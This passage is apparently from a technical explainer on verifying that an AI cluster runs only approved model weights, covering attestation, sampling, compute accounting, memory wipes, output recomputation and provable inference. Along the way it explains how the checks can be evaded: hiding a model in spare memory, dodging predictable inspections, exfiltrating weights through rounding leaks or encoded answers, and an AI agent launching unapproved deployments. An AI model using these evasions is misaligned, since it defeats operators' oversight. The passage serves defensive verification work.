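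2. The host copies the encrypted model into the accelerator's memory and asks it to start.
3. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to that memory.
4. It verifies the programs and the order in which they will run, so the host cannot insert an extra operation or leave one out.
5. It verifies the weights' authentication codes, decrypts the weights in place and runs the model.

The accelerator locks its memory before it checks the model. This removes the time-of-check gap, in which the host could change the weights after the check but before the lock took effect. The weights stay locked until the host unloads the model, and the accelerator encrypts each answer before letting the host read it.

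For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights, the protection generally added less than 0.1 per cent to the time needed to produce an answer, and no measurable loading time. A small model with 125 million weights took 50 to 71 per cent longer to load. Its answers took 16 per cent longer for very short inputs and 0.9 per cent longer for inputs of about 2,000 tokens. Dhar and colleagues tested models that fit on one accelerator with 32 GB of memory. The 140 GB model would need at least five such accelerators, and the design would also have to protect the traffic between them.

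Ascend-CC shows that the weights came from someone who holds the key, but not that the operator approved them. Another person could agree on a separate key with the accelerator and load a different model. To use the design to check for unauthorised models, the operator would have to control who can set up keys or add a list of approved hashes to the firmware. Ascend-CC also disables the debugging commands that would let someone read the accelerator's memory, so an independent checking machine would have to rely on the chip's own reports.

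### Snapshots at random times

A check at start-up, even on the accelerator, does not detect changes made weeks later by someone who gets past the protection. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips record the contents of their memory at unpredictable moments. He wanted governments to be able to verify compliance with rules about training large models, but noted that the method would also suit models answering requests.

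The chip's firmware would occasionally pause the chip briefly, copy the shard of weights in its memory to the owner's storage, and hash the shard. The chip would either keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign the hash, send it to a trusted server and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. An inspector could later ask for the saved weights and check that they match the hash. The snapshots must happen at random times, as Copilot's checks do, or an owner could put other weights in memory just before each one.

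In one of Shavit's examples, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. If an unapproved model ran on four accelerators for 30 days, the chips would take 12 snapshots on average, and the chance of their taking none would be about six in a million. If it ran for eight hours, the chance of catching it would be 12 per cent. If each chip instead took a snapshot every hour on average, an eight-hour run would produce about 32.

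Frequent snapshots can slow training, because thousands of synchronised chips may have to wait for one that has stopped. Pausing one host that answers requests affects fewer machines. An operator that already has the hashes of the approved shards could also compare them immediately with hashes of the weights in memory, and save the weights only after a mismatch.

The firmware must find the weights before it can hash them, and different programs put them in different places. Shavit suggests recording the compiled program and the locations the owner claims to have used, so that an inspector can later use the source code to confirm the claim. A stricter alternative is to have the chip run only programs that a trusted server has checked and signed. Otherwise, an owner could put an unapproved model in memory described as temporary working space. Memory wipes address the same problem by overwriting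 everything that should not be in memory.

The chip must also refuse firmware without the snapshot feature, including older versions that the manufacturer signed before adding it. NVIDIA has used a similar firmware mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs. Shavit does not expect firmware enforcement to stop a determined state with unlimited physical access to its chips. He therefore proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips for damage, since most hardware attacks leave marks that are very hard to hide.

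He had not built the design he proposed, and it has open problems. One is that accelerators also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he saw no straightforward way for a chip to detect when it is training a neural network. Until someone finds a way, he would exempt some chips from the snapshots, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner lets inspectors monitor.

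## Models and machines the check does not look at

If all 1,000 hosts return a match, every one of them holds the approved model. An unauthorised model may still be running on the same hosts, or on a nearby machine that nobody put on the list. Matching hashes cannot establish the sixth premise, that nothing else runs, because they show only that the approved model is present. To establish it, the operator has to account for everything else the cluster contains.

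*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for treaties between states. Inspectors must verify that the owner has accurately declared how AI chips are used, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A hash check helps only with the declared uses. This is a problem for almost any rule about AI development because, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the basic way to break the rule is to do the forbidden thing on hardware that nobody effectively monitors.

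### Where a second model can hide

The simplest place to hide an unauthorised model is a machine that isn't on the list of hosts to check. This might be a test server or an old host that staff recorded as retired but left in its rack. If the check reads only the folder where the approved model should be, it also misses a model stored on an extra drive in a listed host.

If the check searches whole drives, an adversary can disguise the weight file. Renaming it defeats a search for typical file names. Encrypting it defeats a search for the header of a safetensors or GGUF file, because encrypted weights look like random bytes. The weights may also never be on a drive, because a host can receive them over the network straight into memory.

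A server running the approved model has enough accelerator memory to hold another model. According to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a server with eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators has 1.13 TB of accelerator memory, and one with eight newer B300s has 2.14 TB. The approved model, at 140 GB, fills 12 per cent of the first and 7 per cent of the second. Serving programs normally reserve much of the rest for requests in progress, but an adversary could shrink that reserve a little and fit in a 40 GB quantised model. The approved model would still work, but the server could handle slightly fewer requests to it at once.

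An employee could also rent accelerators elsewhere, and an AI agent that can reach outside the cluster might do the same. No inspection of the cluster can detect this. It doesn't contradict the operator's conclusion, which covers only the cluster, but it matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to know about everything a company runs.

### Every large file and every accelerator

An allowlist catches an unapproved file only if the check reads that file. The operator therefore needs a stricter rule that raises an alarm for any large amount of unlisted data, whatever it looks like. Encryption can hide a file's contents but does not make the file smaller. Even after quantisation, the example model takes up about 40 GB, and one with 1.8 billion weights takes up about 1 GB.

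The operator has to set the limit according to the smallest model worth finding. If the limit applies to single files, an adversary can cut a 40 GB model into 100 files of 400 MB and spread them over 100 hosts. Adding up the unexplained bytes on each host and across the cluster is safer. This works well on hosts that hold little except the approved model. On a cluster with tenants, who may store terabytes of their own encrypted data for good reasons, the operator can do little more than cap how much each tenant stores.

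The operator needs to account for memory in a similar way, because a model may be loaded there without ever being stored on a drive. But a large model needs accelerators to run at a useful speed. If each of the 1,000 hosts has eight, the operator has 8,000 accelerators to account for, and each should at any time be running an approved job, demonstrably idle or switched off.

### Checking 50 hosts a night

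A full inspection of a host takes much longer than hashing one model. Reading a 4 TB drive takes 22 minutes, so reading one drive in every host would take 370 hours. Fifty hosts would take about 18 hours, or less than two with ten readers in parallel. An operator might therefore inspect 50 randomly chosen hosts each night.

Suppose ten hosts are running an unauthorised model. The chance that the sample misses all ten is

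950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991 ≈ 0.60

because each of the ten must fall among the 950 hosts that nobody inspects that night. The chance of hitting at least one is about 40 per cent. After seven independent draws, the chance of having missed every time is 0.60⁷, or just under 3 per cent, so a week of inspections finds the model with a probability of about 97 per cent. A single rogue host is much harder to find. The nightly chance is only 5 per cent, and it takes 59 nights to reach 95 per cent.

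These figures assume that inspecting a host that has an unauthorised model always detects the model. If inspection detects it only half the time, the chance of finding at least one of the ten hosts falls to about 22 per cent a night and 83 per cent a week.

Cankaya uses the same mathematics to calculate what an inspector can conclude from a run of clean results. If 300 random checks find nothing, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the devices are in violation. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 checks. As with blocks in a file, the number of checks needed barely depends on the total, so even very large clusters need relatively few. But 0.1 per cent of 100,000 hosts is still 100 hosts, enough to run a substantial hidden service.

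The calculation fails if an adversary can predict which hosts will be drawn. If the operator inspects hosts 1 to 50 on Monday, 51 to 100 on Tuesday and so on, every host is inspected within 20 nights, and the check will find a model that stays on one host. But an adversary who knows the order can keep moving the model to hosts the operator has just inspected, which reduces the chance of finding it to zero.

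Moving the model at random doesn't help the adversary if the draws are independent, because whichever ten hosts are in use tonight have the same 40 per cent chance of an inspection. Moving it does help if the adversary has warning. Staff usually shift a host's work elsewhere before taking the host out of service, and anyone watching the scheduling system can see this happen. The checking machine should therefore keep the draw secret, then cut all 50 selected hosts off from the network at the same moment, before reading any of them. The draw can't select hosts that are missing from the list.

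### An adversary who must stay hidden

A 40 per cent chance of detection may deter the many people who mind being caught, though it would be poor protection against someone who doesn't. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, describes an adversary who is willing to cheat but wants to avoid discovery, and so weighs the expected penalty against the gain, as in the earlier condition pC > G. Cankaya builds his whole design around this kind of adversary, who must stay hidden every time because the defender has to succeed only once.

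Suppose a tenant gains $2,000 for each host that runs an unapproved model for one night. If the chance of discovery on one host is 5 per cent, any penalty above $40,000 makes the violation unprofitable on average. On ten hosts the gain is $20,000 and the chance of discovery is 40 per cent, so the penalty has to exceed $50,000. The two thresholds are close because the chance of discovery grows almost as fast as the gain. A contract with a fixed penalty of $100,000 would deter both violations if the operator could prove the violation and collect the money.

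An employee with a career to lose has good reason to fear discovery, but an intruder in another country may lose only access to the cluster. It is hard to say what an AI agent would lose if discovered, or whether it would consider that loss at all, so an operator worried about agents should aim for a high chance of detection and not count on deterrence.

A patient adversary can also build a copy of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret. Cankaya accepts that the adversary would then use only methods that had proved reliable, but notes that it would have to get past every layer of defence at once. Random sampling helps here because practice cannot reveal which hosts the machine will select on a given night.

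### Inventory and physical inspection

Sampling depends on a complete list of hosts. The operator can compile one list from purchase invoices, another from a count in the racks and a third from the devices that the network switches detect, preferably with different people responsible for each. Any host missing from one of the lists needs an explanation. Counting all 1,000 hosts in the racks takes about 33 hours at two minutes each, which is reasonable once or twice a year. The inspectors should also open some of the cases, because counting servers doesn't reveal an extra drive.

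Power meters provide a cross-check. A server with eight accelerators can draw about 10 kW at full load. One extra server would add only 0.1 per cent to the power draw of a 10 MW cluster. The main meter might not show that increase, but a meter for a single rack would show it clearly.

In Cankaya's design, inspectors continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the cabling of the monitoring equipment, who enters the building and which devices those people touch. Random inspections are enough for checking optical parts, tamper-evident seals and who made a given device. He also wants sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals, because a hidden machine might communicate without a network cable.

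Cankaya considers keeping such covert links below a few kilobits per second much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a 140 GB model would take 35 years to bring in. About 20 words of text could still get out every second, so the limit would keep out new weights but would not stop a model already inside from communicating. Cankaya does not settle how much hidden work is practical at such speeds.

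### Accounting for accelerator hours

Compute accounting goes beyond an inventory of accelerators by recording what each one did. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) sets out a detailed scheme. Dean and Larsen want AI companies to slow down by using less of their computing power to make models more capable, and outsiders would have to be able to verify how the companies divide that power.

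Each company would log every job's GPU-hours, user, chip type and time. It would also record the model's name for jobs that run a model, and the code and datasets for research jobs. It would link each research job to the AI agent that started it and to any further jobs it launched. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, estimate idle time and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then verify them.

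The example cluster's 8,000 accelerators provide 192,000 accelerator-hours a day. Approved jobs, repairs and idle time should add up to that figure, and any shortfall needs investigation. Unlike a hash check, this accounting can expose a rogue deployment that uses the approved weights, because its hours don't belong to any approved job.

An adversary's best option is to hide the hours by recording them in a harmless category. Dean and Larsen's idle category includes spare machines kept ready, downtime and new racks not yet in use, and their example disclosure puts 7 per cent of compute in it. On the example cluster that would be 70 hosts. An operator should accept a claim that a machine is idle only if the machine is switched off or its power readings are consistent with the claim.

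Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough for companies under strong pressure to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent with additional measures. In the example cluster, 6 per cent is 60 hosts, so ten rogue hosts would fall within the error. The estimate is for a whole company with many kinds of work, and the error should be smaller for an operator whose cluster runs a single model. Accounting is still best at finding large diversions, whereas a full inspection of a host can find a small one.

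The operator can also compare the work done with the work the hardware could have done. Cankaya suggests simulating how fully a job should occupy the hardware's memory and processors, then comparing the result with the text the model actually produced. If the accelerators were busy all day but the approved model's output accounts for only 70 per cent of that activity, something else may have used the rest. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling as an unsolved problem.

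Electrical measurements may expose a second job more directly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports tests of a method that uses an external sensor on a GPU's power supply and compares the current with a reference recording of the declared work. The method caught all 188 episodes in which the experimenters hid training beside the declared job of answering requests. The median detection delay was three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

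At that rate, 8,000 accelerators would set off about 900 false alarms an hour, so an operator would need to combine alarms over time or across accelerators before sending anyone to investigate. The rate is uncertain because it comes from a single event. The approved model may also be harder to distinguish from a hidden model that answers requests than from training. The method can also fail without warning if the reference recording is corrupt, as a hash check does when someone has tampered with the reference hash.

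### Filling the spare memory

Another approach is to leave no room in memory for a second model. On a host with eight B200 accelerators, which have 1.44 TB of memory in total, ten copies of the approved model would occupy 1.40 TB. The checking machine could then request random pieces of all ten copies to confirm that they were present.

Identical copies make this test easy to cheat. A host could keep one copy, use it to answer requests about the other nine, and free 1.3 TB. The filling therefore has to be different everywhere. It could be other approved models, copies encrypted with keys that the host doesn't hold, or random data, which no program can compress. If a host deleted 40 GB of the filling to make room for a quantised model, 200 random requests would fail to detect the deletion only about once in 280 attempts.

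The host might also keep the missing data elsewhere and fetch it on request, which response times could reveal. By Cankaya's figures, reading a server's own memory takes around 0.1 microseconds, fetching data from another server's memory takes one to two, and reading from the fastest drives takes at least three. But he knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing responses, and most existing methods need a probe close to the memory they test.

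Filling memory also leaves less for the approved model, which needs working memory for every request it handles. Another program could use any memory the operator leaves free for those requests. The method therefore suits spare hosts better than busy ones.

### Wiping memory and proving it

A memory wipe erases everything in a host's memory, including a model that every search has missed. In *Memory Wipes*, the engineering company Amodo Design describes its first attempt to do this on AI hardware without trusting the host. The checking machine has the host fill its entire memory with prescribed values, then requests values from random locations under a strict time limit. The host can answer reliably only if it has stored the values, which leaves no space for anything else.

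Sending the values over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours for a full rack with 500 TB of memory and storage. The experimenters instead had the host compute them from a short seed. The value for memory location n, called its label, is

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

where H is a hash function and p₁ to pₖ are other locations whose labels the host must compute first. A host that throws a label away has to repeat a long series of hashes to recover it. The time limit must be too short for that. The experimenters assumed a limit of one millisecond, in which their processor could compute 40,900 hashes, and designed the labels so that recovering one took at least 65,536.

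The protection takes a lot of computation because the host has to discard labels that are easy to recompute and keep only the hard ones. If it treated 130 GiB of memory as one structure, it would have to compute about 2,084 labels for every one it kept, which would take 61 hours. Amodo Design cut the time by dividing the memory into small sections and working on them in parallel. Scaling up from tests on a server with H200 accelerators, it estimates 43 minutes for one tray (server unit) of NVIDIA's GB200 system. The company corrected its first published results, which had left out part of the rule about keeping only hard labels.

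The 43 minutes do not include the time needed to fill drives. In the test, a 1 TB drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB per second slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB per second, so filling it took an hour and 35 minutes. At that pace, filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 tray would take about 24 hours.

Wiping can never cover all of a machine's memory, because the wiping program and a minimal operating system have to stay there. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer with 2 GB of memory, the experimenters wiped more than 1,900 MB and all of the attached drive. For large machines, Amodo Design aims to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, enough for only a very small model. Solid-state drives also contain spare capacity that the host computer cannot normally reach, and Cankaya lists what someone might hide there as an open question.

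The host has to wipe everything at the same time, or an adversary could move the model from a drive that has not been wiped to one that has. Hosts that can exchange data pose the same risk, so the operator must either wipe them together or disconnect each one first. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

The company plans to try writing to several drives in parallel, using GPUs to compute the labels for drives, and wiping only part of a system at a time. It is also considering data centres that keep storage outside the trays. In the example cluster, the operator could then wipe the driveless hosts every week, and each 43-minute wipe would take only 0.4 per cent of their time. The operator would still need optical taps on the network, because a wipe does not restrict what a host loads afterwards.

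### Six layers

Baker and colleagues examine how such measures could work together. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, they propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
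| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, which declared work must match | Re-running the declared work probably needs separate trusted machines |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report what they know | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
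| Interviews with staff | Questioning reveals inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from people, networks and signals | Third parties find the results hard to verify |

The layers fail for different reasons, so one can still work when another fails. A forged chip report does not change a power meter's reading, and falsifying both would not stop an engineer from disclosing what they know. Baker and colleagues expect adversaries to be able to get around the three technical layers until research advances considerably, but they think the three that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They also warn that careless verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing.

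The treaty proposal is meant for thousands of chips running for months. Ten rogue hosts with 80 accelerators would be far below that scale, so an operator cannot assume that methods good enough for a treaty would find them. Still, a company could use a version of every layer of the proposal except national intelligence on its own cluster.

The human layers are more useful when more people know about the violation. If ten employees know and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 65 per cent. An engineer working alone has no accomplice who might report the violation, and neither does an AI agent that starts a deployment without any human's knowledge. Against such an agent, the operator has to rely on the technical layers.

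## Checking the cluster's outputs instead of its files

A host's answers are also evidence of which model it runs. A model's output depends on its weights, so the operator can test whether the approved weights could have produced a given answer. Because this test checks the model the host actually used, it can expose changes that a hash of the stored weight file would miss, such as an adapter or a swap in memory.

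How much a checker can learn about a model from its answers depends on what else the checker has. A customer may see only the text, while an operator can also record the settings used to generate each answer and has the approved weights for comparison.

### Judging from text alone

Companies that sell access to a model running on their own machines could save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a customer could notice. Most of the tests used quantised copies.

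One study first trained classifiers, programs that sort texts by their source, to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies. The classifiers were right between 48.7 and 51.7 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same approach had told unrelated models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series with about 80 per cent.

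Asking a model what it is did not help much either. The models could usually name their family and developer, but correctly gave their size or quantisation level less than 5 per cent of the time. A provider can also use a system prompt to tell a model to identify itself as a different one.

A third method compares the statistics of two large sets of answers. With smaller models, it detected 8-bit copies less than 20 per cent of the time. It did better with 70-billion-weight models, but only if the provider used the copy for most requests. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, it flagged the provider about 5 per cent of the time, which was also its false-alarm rate. A more sensitive test would wrongly flag honest providers, because different installations of the same model can produce noticeably different statistics. A dishonest provider could also recognise common test questions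 and send only those to the real model.

Cai and colleagues got stronger evidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, but four of the eleven services they surveyed did not supply any. An operator has the weights, so it can compute these probabilities itself.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving program picks one using pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same weights, prompt, seed and arithmetic always give the same answer, so a trusted machine can check an answer by repeating the computation.

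1. A device outside the host's control records each request and the answer that leaves the host, with the seed and other settings.
2. After the answers have gone out, the checking machine selects some at random.
3. A separate replay machine loads the approved weights, whose hash the checking machine has verified.
4. The replay machine processes the recorded prompt and answer together and computes the probabilities at each position.
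5. The checking machine compares the recorded answer with these results and flags any difference too large to be an accident.

The host must not keep the only record of the cluster's outputs, because it could answer users with an unapproved model and record answers from the approved one instead.

Checking an answer takes less work than writing it. The host has to finish each token before starting the next, but the replay machine already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual gain in throughput at three to ten times. Rechecking 1 per cent of the answers from 1,000 busy hosts would therefore take about one to three extra hosts. The sample can be much smaller because, as with the blocks of a file, 460 random answers have a 99 per cent chance of including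 at least one from a model that wrote one answer in a hundred.

### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines that nobody has tampered with can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions affects the rounding. In the bfloat16 format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 plus 2 is 258.

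A model performs billions of such additions for each token, and their order depends on the hardware, the software and the number of requests in a batch. The replay machine's shortcut of processing a whole answer at once also changes the order, which adds to the differences. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers can vary even when the program always picks the most likely token and the user controls the hardware.

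Most of these differences are too small to affect the text. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Comparing two freshly generated answers would therefore produce many false alarms. The replay machine avoids this by judging each token of the recorded answer in the context of the recorded tokens before it.

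The alternative is to remove the rounding differences. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that many fast serving programs already give identical results if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. They also point to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which has published programs whose results don't depend on the batch and reports little loss of speed. With complete records of these conditions, an operator could require an exact match. Otherwise, it needs a test that allows for rounding differences but still detects a different model.

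### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. Storing them in full takes too much space. For 100,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each, the final activations of a 70-billion-weight model would fill 6.7 TB. An ordinary hash would be small enough, but any rounding difference would change it completely.

TOPLOC keeps only the largest activations, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. The host encodes these values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes less space than listing them. The result is 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, about a thousandth of the space the full activations would need.

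The replay machine checks an answer by recomputing the activations and comparing them with the stored values. Nearly all the exponents, which set the rough size of each number, must match. Where the exponents match, the fractions may differ slightly, but the answer fails if the mean or median difference exceeds a set limit.

Ong and colleagues tested the method on thousands of answers from three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion weights. It detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the two sides used different GPUs or divided the model differently. Checking the answers was up to 100 times as fast as generating them. These results are much better than the text-only audit's, but the models were small, and Ong and colleagues leave 8-bit arithmetic and speculative decoding for future work. Many services save time with speculative decoding,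 in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to confirm.

A more serious weakness is that a host can create a valid fingerprint for text the approved model did not write. The host could answer with an unapproved model, run the approved model over the finished text and store the resulting activations. Rinberg and colleagues point out that such methods show only that a text is consistent with a run of the model. TOPLOC still works against a provider that substitutes a smaller model to save money, because the extra run uses up some of the savings. It is much weaker against an intruder who has the approved weights and doesn't pay for the electricity.

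### Fixing the seed

A host cannot cheat in this way if the checker also knows the seed. The approved model could continue a sentence with any of several tokens, but the seed determines which one it produces. Text from another model will soon contain a token that the approved model would not have produced with that seed.

*DiFR* (2025), by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, uses this fact, and Rinberg and colleagues developed their version at the same time. In vLLM and similar programs, the seed produces a random number g for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks the token with the highest value of

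log p + g

where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose the replay machine computes probabilities of 0.5 for "red", 0.3 for "blue" and 0.2 for "green", and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.10, 1.40 and −0.20. The scores are −0.59, 0.20 and −1.81, so an honest host should have written "blue". If the record contains "red", its score is 0.79 too low, far more than rounding could explain. If the gap were 0.001, the two scores would be nearly tied and an honest host might have picked either token.

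Adding up this evidence over many tokens gives a sensitive test. Rinberg and colleagues report that the token version of DiFR can recognise a 4-bit copy of a model within 300 tokens. Given one answer of that length from the original model and one from the quantised copy, it ranks the copy's answer as more suspicious over 99.9 per cent of the time. The host sends nothing except the answer. A second version compares compressed activations and is as accurate after two tokens, while sending 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier fingerprints. Comparing these results with the text-only audit slightly overstates DiFR's advantage, because that audit used 8-bit copies, which stay closer to the original.

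The host must not choose the seed after writing the answer, because if the answer is very short, it could try many seeds until one fitted the answer. The operator can prevent this by assigning a seed to each request in advance.

Rinberg and colleagues wanted to catch a different offence, the theft of a model's weights. An intruder who controls a host can hide the weights in ordinary answers, for example by choosing between two suitable words to send a 0 or a 1. Any such encoding makes the host depart from the tokens that the seed would select. They tested their detector on four models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, an intruder trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the answers' capacity to carry information, which would make the theft at least 200 times slower. The paper's body gives the false-positive rate for this result as 0.01 per cent, while the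 abstract gives 1 per cent.

At either rate, a busy cluster would produce more flags than staff could investigate one by one. A host with ten times as many flags as its neighbours deserves attention, though the cause may be a software fault. Rinberg and colleagues present detecting such faults as a second use for the method.

### The replay machine's copy

Recomputation compares the cluster's answers with those from a copy of the model, so the copy must be the right one. If only the replay machine holds the wrong weights, nearly every answer fails and staff will soon find the mistake. But every answer passes if the cluster holds the same wrong weights. This could easily happen if the hosts and the replay machine load from the same shared storage, because replacing one file would change both.

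The operator therefore still needs a signed manifest and has to hash the weights that the replay machine loads. Everything that can go wrong with a reference hash can go wrong here too. However, the operator has to be sure of the weights on only one isolated machine instead of on 1,000 hosts that other people use. The operator can load the weights through dm-verity and then keep the machine running only for replay.

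The replay machine is harder to secure than the small checking machine, because running a 140 GB model requires several accelerators, their drivers and a large serving program. It also processes prompts that an adversary may have written. Rinberg and colleagues propose separate hardware and software for it, which is feasible because the replay machine doesn't have to be fast. The checking machine can still choose the sample, verify the weights and record the results.

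The copy must also include the approved system prompt and any approved adapter. Recomputation can then reveal an unapproved adapter or a secret instruction, which a hash of the main weights misses, because either one will usually change the tokens. Like a file hash, recomputation cannot detect someone using the approved model for a forbidden purpose.

### Hashing all traffic at the boundary

Recomputation can check only recorded answers. A host could answer every user with the approved model and also run another model whose output is never recorded. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would record everything entering or leaving the data centre, so that the operator has to account for all of it. They designed it for agreements in which an inspector wants proof but the operator doesn't want to reveal its data.

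1. The gateway sits just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption used on the internet. Every link to the outside world has to pass through such a gateway.
2. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could hold a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information.
3. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the inspector, who records when each one arrived.
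4. The operator stores the contents.
5. Later the inspector picks some hashes, and the operator must send the matching contents to a separate secure facility. Machines there replay the computation without showing the contents to the inspector.

The operator cannot invent a harmless record afterwards, because it would need different contents with the same hash.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Some header fields must contain random numbers, and whoever chose those numbers could use them to send hidden messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so the result is random if either side is honest. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment without interfering with it. For example, the operator can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes.

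This design limits hidden work by making it hard to get the results out of the cluster, but it doesn't stop a second model from running inside. Cankaya and colleagues also leave incoming messages unrestricted, because users can write whatever they like in their prompts.

The largest remaining leak comes from the tolerance for rounding. If the replay accepts small deviations, an adversary can use them to carry about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. The example cluster, with 8,000 accelerators at the same speed, would leak 1.6 megabits per second. An adversary could smuggle out the 140 GB model in about eight days, or a hidden model could send out more than 30,000 words of text every second. These are worst cases, in which the adversary controls every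 answer and the cluster is always busy. Even so, the operator has a strong reason to make its computations exactly repeatable, because that would almost eliminate the leak.

An adversary could also send messages by faking hardware failures, because the point where an answer breaks off can carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at only about 1,000 bits a day for the 200,000-GPU cluster.

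The operator has to store whatever the gateway hashes. Services that send answers word by word wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, so the example cluster would produce up to 276 TB of outgoing traffic a day at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues consider storage on this scale a negligible part of a data centre's costs. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has yet tested the complete design, which also depends on guards and sensors to stop data from leaving by another route, such as a hidden radio.

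A company checking its own cluster needs only part of this. It can store the traffic itself and doesn't have to hide anything from an inspector. It still needs the tap on every outside link, and it should look for traffic it can't match to an approved job.

### FlashProve

Recomputation requires the weights, which a customer or regulator usually doesn't have. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation was correct without revealing secret inputs such as the weights. The checker doesn't have to repeat the computation or trust the machine that performed it.

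Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for language models. Ong and colleagues describe an earlier system, zkLLM, that took 986 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-weight model and 803 seconds to check the proof. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove and more than 18 days to check.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November. The provider first computes a commitment, a short value that, like a hash, ties it to one exact set of weights. For each answer, the provider then produces a proof that the model with those weights generated the tokens. The proofs rely on hash functions, and Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that Anthropic expects the proofs to withstand quantum computers.

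Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, which reduces the work of proving. The system also proves requests in batches after the model has answered them, and moves the weights through the GPU one layer at a time, so a single H100 with 80 GB of memory is enough.

| Step | Cost for Llama 4 Maverick |
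|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Prove 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | About 225 seconds on one H100, or 110 tokens per second |
| Prove one request by itself | About a minute, or 17 tokens per second |
| Send the evidence to the checker | 6.5 MB once, then 19 MB per request |
| Check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

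Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of proving at still about 72 times the GPU time of running the model in ordinary use, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Recomputation takes between a tenth and a third of the original time, so an operator that holds the weights has little reason to use proofs, but they are useful when the checker must not see the weights.

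FlashProve is a prototype that handles requests of up to 1,024 tokens. Anthropic calls it "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". Anthropic's AI model Claude helped to build the system, so the researchers wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. These show, among other things, that the method rejects false claims. The Lean proofs cover a slow reference program for checking proofs, and a faster program for daily use agreed with it on every test. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe exactly the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

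A proof also doesn't show that the committed model is the approved one. The operator, or an auditor with access to the weights, has to compute the commitment from the approved file and record it, just as with a reference hash. Constantin lists checking that a provider's chips serve only approved models as a possible use for regulators. FlashProve can do only part of this, because it proves that an answer came from the committed model but doesn't show what else the chips ran. The provider could also produce the proof on a different machine from the one that answered.

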